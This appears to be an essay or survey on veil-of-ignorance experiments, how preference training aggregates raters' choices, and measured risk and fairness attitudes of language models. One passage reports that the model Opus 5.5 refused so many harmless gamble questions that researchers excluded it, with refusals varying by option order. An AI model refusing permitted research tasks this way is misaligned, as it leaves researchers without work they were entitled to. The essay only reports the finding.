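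The researchers also point out that participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than the control group did. The odds of mentioning it were about twice as high in studies 1, 2 and 5, and 1.7 times as high in study 3. The researchers describe the pattern as holding in all five studies, but the difference in study 4 was not significant after correction (p = 0.06). Part of this difference would arise even if the veil affected only caution, because the veil led more people to make a choice they could describe as fair. People in the control group could also give another obvious explanation, that the principle helped their own field.

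Study 5 is the best support for the researchers' reading, because participants had no phrase about disadvantaged players to repeat and those behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often. However, they weren't reliably more likely to choose the prioritarian principle. In study 4, the veil changed people's choices without a significant increase in mentions of fairness. If the veil works by making people think about fairness, which then leads them to help the worst-off, the two effects should appear together. The studies had only about 200 people each, so each may have missed one of the effects by chance.

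### What the bots suggest

When participants know that the other players are bots, someone motivated only by fairness has no reason to give up part of their expected harvest, because no other person can end up poor. A risk-averse participant has the same reason as before, because they could still end up poor themselves. The veil effect persisted under this condition in study 4, with an odds ratio of 4.5, so at least some of it may come from risk aversion.

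Two other results fit this reading. People were not significantly more likely to stand by choices made behind the veil, which is what we would expect if they had chosen the prioritarian principle as insurance. Attitudes to risk also explained slightly more than in study 1, and stated fairness explained much less.

But people may treat computer players as though they were human, or answer as if they were setting a rule for AI systems in general. Weidinger and colleagues were surprised that participants in study 4 still gave fairness as a reason, although participants in study 2, who thought the others were people, had 1.7 times the odds of mentioning it. If the participants in study 4 were trying to be fair to bots, their choices reflect a habit or rule more than concern for anyone's welfare. If they weren't, they were using the word "fair" for a choice they had made for another reason. The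 interval for the veil effect's odds ratio in study 4 runs from 1.4 to 16.8, which is too wide to show whether removing the other people weakened the effect.

### The missing private gamble

None of the five studies asked participants to choose between the same harvests as a gamble affecting only themselves. People in the control group knew which field was theirs, so they differed from those behind the veil both in whether they could favour their own field and in whether they faced any risk.

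With the harvests in the earlier example, a person playing alone would choose between an equal chance of 18, 28, 40 or 60 trees and an equal chance of 10, 20, 52 or 72. There would be no other players, not even bots. Suppose 65% choose the prioritarian principle behind the veil. The private choices could then come out in several ways:

| Choose the safer harvests when alone | What this would suggest |
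|---|---|
| 65% | Caution can account for the average choice behind the veil |
| 40% | The presence of other people adds 25 percentage points |
| 85% | The presence of other people makes participants favour the larger total |

If each participant made both choices, as in the experiment by Heufer and colleagues, the researchers could also tell whether the effects of opposite motives were cancelling each other out. Both tasks would need neutral labels, because a description of disadvantaged players makes no sense when someone plays alone. Otherwise, the wording could make choices differ between the tasks in a way that looks like concern for others.

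The small stakes somewhat support the fairness reading even without this control. A £1.50 bonus is a tiny part of anyone's income, so under expected utility theory a selfish person has almost no reason to be cautious about it. But people are often cautious about small sums, as the students in Schildberg-Hörisch's private task were.

Participants also had only two principles to choose from. Someone who wanted a minimum harvest for everyone, but otherwise as many trees as possible, had to pick whichever came closer. In a classic experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, groups of students considered four principles, one of which maximised average income while guaranteeing a minimum. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes that experiment and repeats it with AI agents. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing principles that combine a maximum average with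 a guaranteed minimum for AI, because they were popular in earlier research.

The researchers told Dolan they would like to see whether the findings replicate in other regions and cultures, and with other uses of AI. Weidinger and Gabriel described the work to Nautilus as a "proof of concept" and said such experiments could not settle the principles for AI without democratically legitimate processes.

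### Driverless cars

Caution is easier to rule out when the only possible outcomes are living and dying. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, described a driverless car with one passenger that can't avoid an accident involving three pedestrians. Participants had an equal chance of being any of the four people and chose among three behaviours with neutral labels:

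| Behaviour | Passenger survives | Pedestrian 1 survives | Pedestrian 2 survives | Pedestrian 3 survives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger-protecting | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| Utilitarian | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 74.5% |
| Maximin | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 52% |

A selfish person behind the veil has a 74.5% chance of surviving under the utilitarian behaviour and 52% under maximin. With only two outcomes, the curvature of their utility function makes no difference, so Carol would choose the utilitarian behaviour whatever her ρ. (Bruno and colleagues describe maximin's expected value as only just below the utilitarian one, but their own percentages show a large difference.)

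Many people chose maximin anyway. The researchers used a "thick" veil, which hid which survival chances belonged to which role, and a "thin" veil, which showed the chances for each role but hid the participant's own role. The first study had 239 Italian participants, who always saw the thick veil first. The second had 76, who saw the veils in random order and judged two accidents under each.

| | Utilitarian | Maximin |
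|---|---|---|
| First study, thick veil | 63.6% | 32.6% |
| First study, thin veil | 51.9% | 41.8% |
| Second study, thick veil | 46.1% | 50.7% |
| Second study, thin veil | 38.4% | 57.0% |

The researchers based the thick veil on Rawls and expected more maximin choices behind it, but found fewer in the first study. In the second study, the difference between the veils was not significant. Participants behind the thick veil still knew the odds of being each person, which Rawls's veil would have hidden.

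Within expected utility theory, self-interested risk aversion can't explain the maximin choices. People may have wanted everyone to have a more equal chance of surviving (ex ante fairness), or they may have read the percentages as amounts and avoided the option with a 1% in it. The accidents were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by miscalculating. The veil also didn't clearly make maximin more popular. When participants in the first study knew their role, 33.5% chose maximin, about as many as behind the thick veil.

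Bruno and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Karen Huang and colleagues, in which participants had a one in ten chance of being a car's only passenger and a nine in ten chance of being one of nine pedestrians. The veil made them more willing to sacrifice the passenger. Critics objected that the odds appealed to self-interest, since most participants could expect to be pedestrians. Harsanyi's theory requires these odds, because his observer has an equal chance of being each of the ten people. But with these odds, a selfish person would make the same choice as an impartial one. The veil made people more likely to favour the larger total in this experiment and the worst-off in the harvesting game, and a cautious, selfish person would have shifted the same way in both.

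### Newer studies of sharing what AI produces

More recently, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries about sharing wealth from AI. When budgets were limited, 55% preferred to give more to fewer people in genuine need. Asked which regions a fund should serve first, 64% chose the poorest, even if AI had not caused their poverty, and 65% would start where need was greatest, even if that made distribution slower. Respondents knew their own circumstances, so those who expected to need help had a selfish reason to favour need. The sample was also young and had reliable internet access, so it doesn't represent the world's population.

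Vesely and Amaris (2025), in *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution*, had 750 people choose between income distributions. Participants chose somewhat more equal distributions when AI had caused the initial inequality. If the amounts and odds are the same, a person's risk aversion (ρ) doesn't explain this shift, so people may care about the cause of the inequality in itself. But mentioning AI could also make them more worried about their own future income, in which case the shift would still reflect risk aversion.

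Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, came closer to removing self-interest. They asked Americans to pick the best compromise among three health proposals that would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts. In one case, one proposal would save each group $51 on a medical visit, and another would save two groups $101 each and the third group $1. The second has the larger total, but the first has the larger *Nash product* (the three benefits multiplied together). In a set of cases where the two rules led to different choices, between 54% and 76% of answers favoured the Nash product, depending on which charts people saw, and between 11% and 18% favoured the total. People also preferred the Nash product to maximin when those two rules led to different choices.

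Ranking proposals by the Nash product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms of the benefits. A selfish person with a ρ of 1 and an equal chance of belonging to each group would also rank them this way. These participants were judging proposals for other people, so their answers show that a preference for equality with the same curvature as Carol's can appear when the chooser faces no risk.

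But that curvature depends on the baseline from which we count. If each group already has savings of 100 dollars and we multiply the totals instead of the new benefits, the unequal proposal now has the larger product, about 4.1 million against 3.4 million. A developer who wanted an AI system to follow this rule would first have to decide whether to count only what the system distributes or also what people already have.

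## What preference training learns, and how the data could be split

Moore and colleagues told their participants how much each group would gain. The raters who help to train AI systems usually just mark the better of two answers, and developers most often turn those marks into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. As Lambert sets it out, the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

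$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Developers train the reward model by making

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

as small as possible on average, which makes the recorded marks as likely as possible.

Suppose an assistant can recommend giving two people 50 each, or giving one 100 and the other 20. If 70 out of 100 raters behind a veil of ignorance prefer the equal split, the reward model will score that split about 0.85 higher, because σ(0.85) is 70%. The developer learns only this difference. The scores have no natural zero, because adding the same number to all of them would not change the predicted choices.

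### Three scales that look alike

The size of a score difference depends on how consistently people choose. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write the chance that a rater prefers a to b as

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\left(\frac{u(a) - u(b)}{\tau}\right)$$

where u is the rater's utility and τ (tau) is the amount of noise in their choices. They then set τ to 1 for simplicity. But a rater with a utility difference of 2 and a τ of 2 chooses exactly like one with a difference of 1 and a τ of 1. The marks reveal only the ratio.

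Economists call this formula the binary logit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat 2026) warns that training on such scores is not welfare analysis unless some theory connects them to people's welfare. In an example from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum 2025), nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives the two improvements the same value.

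It is easy to confuse three scales here:

| Scale | What makes a difference large |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry score | People nearly always pick the same option |
| Utility revealed by lotteries | People accept large risks to get the better option |
| Welfare | The better option improves someone's life a lot |

Treating the scores as lottery utilities can make people look cautious when they aren't. Suppose raters compare sure payments to themselves, picking 100 over 50 in 97% of cases and 50 over 20 in 99%, with the rest being slips. If 20 has a score of 0, then 50 scores 4.6 and 100 scores 8.1. An even chance of 100 or 20 would average about 4.0, so a system that treated the scores as utilities would take the certain 50. If the two error rates were swapped, it would take the gamble. Carol and Frank both prefer more money to less, so either could have given these answers.

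Comparisons between answers whose results are certain therefore don't identify risk aversion or fairness concern, since cautious raters, fair-minded raters or a mixture could all produce the 0.85. Comparisons between texts that describe gambles contain some information about risk, but developers can use it only if they record the odds and who bears the risk.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a habit of preferring concise answers or familiar formats can look just like a real preference in Bradley-Terry scores. "50 each" is short and familiar, so part of its higher score might come from habit rather than from risk aversion or fairness concern.

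Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only better-or-worse comparisons can always find the model people would most prefer. They therefore asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. The labelers reported that each judgment took 6–10% longer than a better-or-worse comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on better-or-worse comparisons.

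Willingness to pay helps distinguish a spelling error from dangerous advice, but it doesn't separate caution from fairness. The payments were hypothetical, and Whitfill and Slocum assume that every extra dollar is worth the same to a labeler, which rules out the curvature that ρ measures. They also suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This makes the amounts easier to combine across labelers, but it removes any information about whether one labeler cares more than another overall.

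### Averaging over users

Raters disagree, so a developer needs a way to combine their preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, aim for the average utility of all users and justify this with Harsanyi's theorem. They note in a footnote, however, that their utilities are over "deterministic outcomes, rather than stochastic prospects (lotteries), as in the utilitarian theorem".

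The premises of Harsanyi's theorem concern how people and society rank lotteries, and the utilities in his sum represent each person's ranking. An average of scores for outcomes without risk may still be a reasonable target, but the theorem doesn't support it.

The difference affects how much each person counts. Suppose Ann picks one answer over another 95% of the time, while Ben picks the other answer 60% of the time. If both have the same τ, as Aouad and colleagues assume, Ann's utility difference is 2.9 and Ben's is 0.4 in the opposite direction. Averaging these differences would let Ann outweigh seven people like Ben. She might care seven times as much, or she might just answer more carefully.

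Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also cite Harsanyi, to justify considering only weighted sums of individual utilities. They use a Bradley-Terry model to infer each participant's utilities from that person's choices, so the same doubt applies.

Ordinary preference training doesn't even recover users' average utility. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of users slightly prefer a new option, with a utility difference of 1, and 30% strongly oppose it. If the opponents' difference is 3, the option lowers average utility by 0.2, so it should lose. But about 53% of the preference labels favour it, and a reward model fitted to everyone's labels together scores it higher. The option would still win if the opponents' difference were 300, because they already reject it 95% of the time at a difference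 of 3, so stronger opposition hardly changes the data.

Their remedy, the sign estimator, trains the model to match the majority's choice on each pair. They prove that this recovers the order of average utilities if individual differences are spread symmetrically around the average. In a test with 200 simulated people, based on interviews with real people, it reduced disagreement with the average preference from 12% of pairs to 8%. But the spread isn't symmetric in the 70/30 example, and the sign estimator would choose the wrong option there too.

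Under the assumptions of Wojtowicz and colleagues, ordinary training on everyone's ratings together produces a system with the same average effect on people as one that picks a rater at random for each request and follows that rater's choice. The developer therefore gives people different weights by choosing the raters.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues from controlled preference data that averaging raters' preferences can serve a minority badly. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed an alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. According to *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), it learns a separate reward model for each group of raters and trains the system to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. *SharedRep-RLHF* also reports that the trained system's answers get worse for the minority as its share of the data shrinks.

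A related method, group-robust DPO, trains the system directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and gives extra weight to the group with the highest training loss. The survey *RLHF* (2025) reports that this narrowed the loss gap between the best-served and worst-served groups by 34% without lowering the average win rate. But a high loss means that the system fits a group's marks poorly, not necessarily that the group is badly off in any other sense.

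Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise the weighted sum while guaranteeing each person a minimum. Anyone who would fall below the minimum gets just enough extra weight to prevent it. Setting the minimum as high as possible gives maximin. They tried this on the choices of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. Averaging and ordinary training both left some people worse off than if the system had chosen at random. Setting a minimum prevented this, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose, mainly because protecting a small number of people greatly reduced the welfare of others.

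Maximin also needs information that the scores don't contain. To find the worst-off group, a developer has to compare levels between groups, and Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding 3 to all of one group's scores predicts exactly the same marks:

| | Group X | Group Y | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Answer A, with 3 added for Y | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
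| Answer B, with 3 added for Y | 1 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1 |

Averaging favours A both before and after the addition, while maximin switches from B to A. A developer can set the zero point by convention. Wojtowicz and colleagues set it at the result of choosing randomly between the two answers. This is sensible, but it has little to do with who is poor or ill.

Raters mark the answers they prefer, but the developer decides whether to average the resulting scores or protect whoever has the lowest one. A developer could average the scores even if every rater would put the worst-off first, or use MaxMin-RLHF to protect the worst-off group even if every rater would favour the larger total for strangers. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that setting weights and minimums concentrates power in whoever sets them, and they leave open who that should be.

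### Four kinds of question

A developer who wanted to know which rule people support, and how much of their caution is selfish, could collect the data in four parts. This design is an inference from the economic experiments, and the papers discussed here don't report that any AI developer has used it. Each participant would answer all four kinds of question, with the same amounts throughout:

1. **Private gambles.** The participant chooses between an even chance of 100 or 20 and a certain amount, and nobody else receives anything. The certain amount changes until the participant switches.
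2. **Certain allocations with a stake.** The participant chooses between an equal payment to both people and an unequal one. In half of the questions the participant would get the 100, and in the other half the 20.
3. **Allocations as a spectator.** The participant gets a fixed fee and makes the same kind of choice for two strangers.
4. **Choices behind the veil.** The participant chooses between an equal rule and one that pays 100 and 20, with an even chance of either place. The developer doesn't use these answers to estimate anything and keeps them as a test.

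The order should be random, and participants should answer some of the private gambles twice so that the developer can see how much their answers change during a session. All four parts should use the same format, because people may show more or less risk aversion when they choose between options than when they state what an option is worth. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) estimates that difference separately from the noise in each method.

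The choices should also involve real money. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) argues that hypothetical choices between gambles don't predict actual ones.

### Fitting the answers and testing the result

Each part needs a formula for the value V of an option, in money. The simplest versions already appear in the economic literature:

| Part | Value of an option | Parameters |
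|---|---|---|
| Private gamble | $\left(\sum_j p_j\, y_j^{1-\rho}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)}$ | ρ |
| Allocation with a stake | $x - \alpha\max(y-x,0) - \beta\max(x-y,0)$ | α, β |
| Allocation as a spectator | $\left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^k + \tfrac{1}{2}y^k\right)^{1/k}$ | k |

In the first row, p_j is the probability of receiving y_j, and the formula gives the certain amount that is as good as the gamble. In the second row, x is the participant's own payment and y is the other person's. In the third, x and y are the strangers' payments, and a lower k means a stronger preference for equality. When ρ is 1 or k is 0, a geometric mean replaces the formula.

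The developer then looks for the parameters that make the answers most likely:

$$\log L = \sum_{i}\sum_{q=1}^{3}\sum_{t}\log \sigma\left(\frac{V_q(\text{chosen}) - V_q(\text{rejected})}{\tau_{iq}}\right)$$

The sums run over participants i, the first three kinds of question q, and the questions t of each kind. This is the Bradley-Terry likelihood, except that a formula replaces the free score and τ stays in. V is measured in money, so τ is too. If τ is 5, a participant picks the option worth 5 more to them 73% of the time.

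The fit gives each participant a ρ, α, β and k, plus a noise level for each of the three parts. With few answers per person, the developer should also estimate how the parameters vary across the population. This pulls unreliable individual estimates towards the average.

The choices behind the veil then test competing explanations. Consider again the person with a ρ of 1 and an α and β of 0.05, and suppose that their k is −1. The equal payment at which this person should switch between the rules depends on what drives the choice:

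| Explanation of the choice behind the veil | Predicted switching point |
|---|---|
| Caution alone (ρ) | 44.7 |
| Caution and a dislike of gaps (ρ, α and β) | 39.2 |
| The rule they use as a spectator (k) | 33.3 |

An offer of 42 each is useful here because only a person driven by caution alone should refuse it. An offer of 36 each distinguishes the spectator's rule from the other two.

The developer can compare the explanations by how much probability each gives to the actual answers. Even a perfect model will miss some answers, so the developer can use the repeated private gambles to estimate roughly how predictable people are. If all three explanations do poorly, something is missing, such as a concern for equal chances, and the developer should not rely on the estimates for decisions about groups.

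Economists have tried most of the pieces:

- Heufer and colleagues paired private gambles with choices behind the veil.
- Zame and colleagues came closest to the whole design by testing links between personal and social choices, but had no spectator part.
- *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) fitted preference parameters and a measure of noise to choices made with and without a veil. It used both kinds for the estimates, so neither served as a separate test.
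- Feldman and López Vargas predicted held-out decisions, but held back a tenth of all decisions instead of one whole kind.
- *Labor Market Returns to Education and Intra-family Educational Inequality* (2026) estimated inequality aversion separately for 246 parents who divided payoffs between two children.

Combining all four parts and training an AI system on the results both remain untested in this work. Better predictions of veil choices would show that the model describes people well, but not that a system trained on it would serve them better.

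### What the split would change

The next table compares two populations that would produce the earlier result, in which 70 of 100 raters preferred the equal split. In both populations, the other 30 raters are selfish and risk neutral. The table assumes that cautious people like Carol would choose the larger total for strangers, while people like Frank would choose equality.

| | 40 like Carol, 30 like Frank | 10 like Carol, 60 like Frank |
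|---|---|---|
| Prefer the equal split behind the veil | 70 | 70 |
| Score difference in the reward model | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Want the certain 50 when only they are affected | 40 | 10 |
| Choose 50 each for two strangers | 30 | 60 |

The reward model is the same for both populations. A system trained on it alone would favour the safe option for a single user, although most people in either population would want the gamble. It would also favour equality between strangers, which only the second population supports.

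With the split data, a developer could treat the two situations separately. When the outcome affects one user, the system would use that user's own ρ, so Carol would get the certain 50 and Frank the gamble. When it affects strangers, the system could follow the answers raters gave as spectators. The developer could train this by generating comparisons from the fitted formulas, stating in each one who bears the outcome, and adding them to the ordinary training data.

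The developer also makes a choice by using each user's own ρ. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish AI agents that act as proxies, copying their users' attitudes to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitudes to risk the developer sets or limits. A developer who prefers the second approach would still need to know how cautious users are to judge how often the tool would act against their wishes.

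After splitting the data, the developer still has to choose a rule for decisions that affect groups. Suppose two strangers, each with a ρ of 0.5, could receive either 100 and 20 or 50 each. Under Harsanyi's rule, 100 and 20 is better. Raters who have a k of −1 as spectators would choose 50 each, because they consider 100 and 20 only as good as 33.3 each. A developer who thinks the public should set the rule would follow the raters.

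A critic could object that nobody should correct the choices people make behind the veil. Cooper and colleagues raise a similar worry about adjusting answers for the way people overweight small probabilities. They call it a bold claim that a researcher's model of voters' preferences is more accurate than what the voters report. I think this objection is strong when people have knowingly chosen a rule for their own society, but weaker when a developer applies their choices to strangers or private decisions that they were never asked about. Keeping the original choices alongside the corrected estimates would let others check what the correction changed.

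### Questions, noise and goods other than money

The design needs far more decisions from each person than ordinary preference labeling does. Heufer and colleagues asked each person for 80 decisions, and Feldman and López Vargas asked for 178. Agranov and colleagues estimated four parameters per person from at most 12 answers, and these estimates disagreed with their direct comparisons.

A rough calculation shows why short questionnaires struggle. If someone's τ is 5 and every question falls right at their switching point, the standard error of that point after n questions is

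$$\frac{2\tau}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 12 questions, the standard error of a switching point is 2.9. The participant in the earlier example switches at 44.7 when alone and 39.2 behind the veil, a gap of 5.5. With 12 questions of each kind, the standard error of the gap is 4.1, so the gap could easily be noise. With 50 of each kind, the standard error falls to 2, which is just about small enough to distinguish the gap from noise. Real questions won't all fall at the switching point, so the actual standard errors will be larger.

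Estimating the average gap takes much less data from each person than estimating an individual's gap. With 200 people each answering 12 questions of each kind, noise in the answers adds only about 0.3 to the standard error of the average gap. A developer could therefore put a few hundred paid participants through the full design to learn about the population. Individual users would answer questions about only a few private gambles, and the system would rely mostly on the population results until it had more data from each user.

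Individual estimates can also be extreme. Among the 246 parents, about 13% were classed as maximin and 11% as caring only about the total. Some may really hold those views, but short questionnaires can also produce extreme estimates for people with more moderate views. Even the parents classed as caring only about the total often chose the most equal division when several divisions had the same total.

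The hardest problem may be moving from money to the other things that AI systems allocate. Someone may take risks with 100 dollars but not with their health, and an hour of tutoring may be worth far more to one student than to another. Cooper and colleagues point out that the life-satisfaction scale has no natural unit for comparing or adding up people's scores. They gave everyone the same five descriptions of lives as reference points, and varied whether people rated those lives before or after the gambles. A developer would need similar reference points for each new good.

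Some questions would also have to compare different goods with each other. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code gives no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. Likewise, a developer who wants to apply estimates from questions about money to a system that allocates tutoring would need some choices between money and tutoring. The developer would also need some gambles over hours of tutoring, to check whether ρ is the same as for money.

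## Attitudes to risk and inequality measured in language models

Researchers have started giving language models the same gambles and division tasks that economists give to people. Most of the recent models they tested are close to risk neutral when the stakes are small. In the division tasks, models have proposed equal outcomes less often than people do, and newer models still judge fairness differently from people. None of the studies below measures attitudes to both risk and inequality in one model with the same amounts, so they can't show whether a model that picks 50 each resembles Carol, Frank or neither.

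### Gambles for tokens and dollars

Mikaelson and colleagues tested nine models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each question gives the model a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. In the basic version, the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure amount ranges from 5 to 15 tokens. The tokens have no value outside the experiment. The model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers estimate the sure amount at which it switches from the gamble to the sure amount. A model that chooses the gamble over 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 scores about 9.5, which they count as risk neutral.

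OpenAI's full-size models have moved towards that score. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Under the formula for ρ, even GPT-4.1, the most cautious of the three, has a ρ of only about 0.3, which is below the 0.65 Carol needed to prefer a certain 50 to an even chance of 100 or 20.

The researchers also reworded the basic question in 68 ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding that a financial advisor would review it. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.6 hardly changed their answers. Opus 5 was much less stable: its switching point moved by 0.95 tokens when the two options swapped places, and by 1.46 depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of their analysis. In one scenario it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came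 first and 1% when the sure option did.

A model can give stable answers to one question and still change its attitude to risk as the sums grow. In another test, the gamble paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times its average value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table gives the approximate share of the average that each model would give up to get a certain payment instead, and the ρ this implies.

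| Model | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million | ρ at $10 | ρ at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0% | 8% | 0 | 0.6 |

Someone with constant relative risk aversion would give up the same share at every scale, so no single ρ describes these four models. If the formula held at each scale, only Sonnet 5 would choose like Carol when the stakes were small, but three of the four would when they were large. (Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral throughout.)

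Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more neutral because they more often pick the option with the higher average. Most of the older models could calculate the average too, but they more often chose against it because of the story around the gamble. Among replies that followed the average, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested. The models chose between two investment portfolios by answering with a single letter, which left no room to write out a calculation. Investment was also the only realistic scenario in which Mikaelson and colleagues found GPT-5.6 strongly cautious. The two results are therefore compatible, but they show how much a model's measured attitude to risk depends on the task.

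The models Buchanan and Foster tested never preferred a portfolio that was worse in both return and risk. But when two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one label, so the researchers asked every question in both orders and corrected for the difference. Adding a third, clearly worse portfolio also changed how strongly some models preferred one of the original two.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) estimated risk aversion separately from the consistency of choices and found that GPT and Gemini models were more risk-averse than people, while Claude and DeepSeek models sought risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most models keep their position relative to other models across very different tasks. This can be true even if ρ changes with the stakes, since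 one model can remain more cautious than another while both become more cautious.

### Caution without a payoff

Carol may turn down a gamble because she dislikes uncertainty or because she has little use for more money. When a model gambles for worthless tokens, it is not obvious that either reason applies.

A model's cautious answer may instead be a prediction of what someone else would prefer. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose for themselves, for another AI system or for a person. Five of the nine models chose differently depending on the recipient, and all five were most cautious for the person. Opus 5 switched at 9.10 tokens for itself and at a more cautious 7.98 for a person, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 switched at 9.60 and 7.76. This resembles the caution Buchak thinks we owe to strangers, but the models may only have been predicting that people are risk-averse, since the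 instructions asked them to estimate what the person would want.

Models may also default to a risk-free option when choices are tied. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), OpenAI models calculated that three options had the same average and called them equally good. When the researcher made them choose, they took the risk-free one every time. A test that used only such options would class these models as risk-averse, although a gamble with a slightly higher average might have changed their answers.

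Sometimes a model doesn't accept that more of the payoff is better. One scenario offered a choice between making 14 out of every 100 decisions without human review and an even chance of making 80 or 10. Opus 5 took the 14 and wrote, "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake." If that explanation is right, the model gave up nothing it wanted, and its choice says little about risk. (Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's explanations may not match what actually produced its answer.)

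The measurements are still useful despite these doubts. If a model manages someone's savings too cautiously, the person loses the same amount whether the cause is a preference, a habit or a wrong prediction of what the user wants. We can use ρ to describe what the model does without claiming that it has preferences. But the cause matters when we predict what the model will do elsewhere. A tie-breaking habit stops affecting choices once one option is better, while a prediction about users should change when the model gets more information about them.

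### Dividing things between other people

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models to find the fairest way to divide items among people who valued them differently. They compared the answers with those from an earlier questionnaire for people. In most of the problems, the chooser received nothing, so selfish caution could not affect the answer. One problem had three items, 5 units of money and three people, here called Lena, Omar and Tess:

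| | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Lena | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Value to Omar | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Value to Tess | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If Lena gets the first item, Omar the second and Tess the third, their shares are worth 45, 40 and 45. Giving Omar the money brings everyone to 45. Among the people asked, 55.1% proposed this division, while GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never did. In another problem, people proposed an equal division more often than any other answer (32.6%), but GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 tries and the other models never did.

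Equality can conflict with *envy-freeness*, which means that nobody would rather have another person's share. If each person gets 45, Tess would still prefer Lena's item, which Tess values at 50. Giving Tess the money removes her envy but leaves the three with 45, 40 and 50. In problems without money, the models often proposed envy-free divisions but seldom equal ones.

The models may have failed to find the equal division rather than rejected it. When Hosseini and Khanna listed four or five possible divisions, GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually picked it too, but Gemini and Llama rarely did. When they told the models to care about minimising inequality but gave them no list, GPT-4o succeeded in only about 17% of its answers and the others did worse. So for GPT-4o and Claude, much of the gap was probably a failure to work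 out the equal division.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with 150 people. Each participant played one of four pirates sharing ten items, and either said whether their share was acceptable or chose whether to swap it for someone else's. For the same types of division, people accepted 80% of shares when they saw only their own items and 86% when they saw everyone's. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33% and 19%, respectively.

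The models also took more than 80% of the swaps that benefited both sides, while people took fewer than half. But most models never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, though many people did. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matching person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the much smaller Phi-4-14B.

Newer models therefore still differ from people, but this test differed from the earlier one because the pirates judged their own shares, while the earlier models mostly divided items among others. Neither study shows whether GPT-5.6 would now propose 45 each for Lena, Omar and Tess.

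The pirate answers also don't show whether a model shares Frank's dislike of gaps. Rejecting a share because someone else has a better one fits a positive α, but refusing to give anything up also fits selfishness. The written reasoning of three models suggests that the question determined their standard. When asked whether a share was acceptable, they mostly compared it with a quarter of the total or with the other shares. When asked about swapping, they mostly considered their own gain, except when the division was envy-free.

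### Separating preferences from mistakes

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate what a model values and how it makes mistakes at the same time. They start with a formula for the value of an outcome:

$$U = \theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\right] - \theta_{eq}|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E$$

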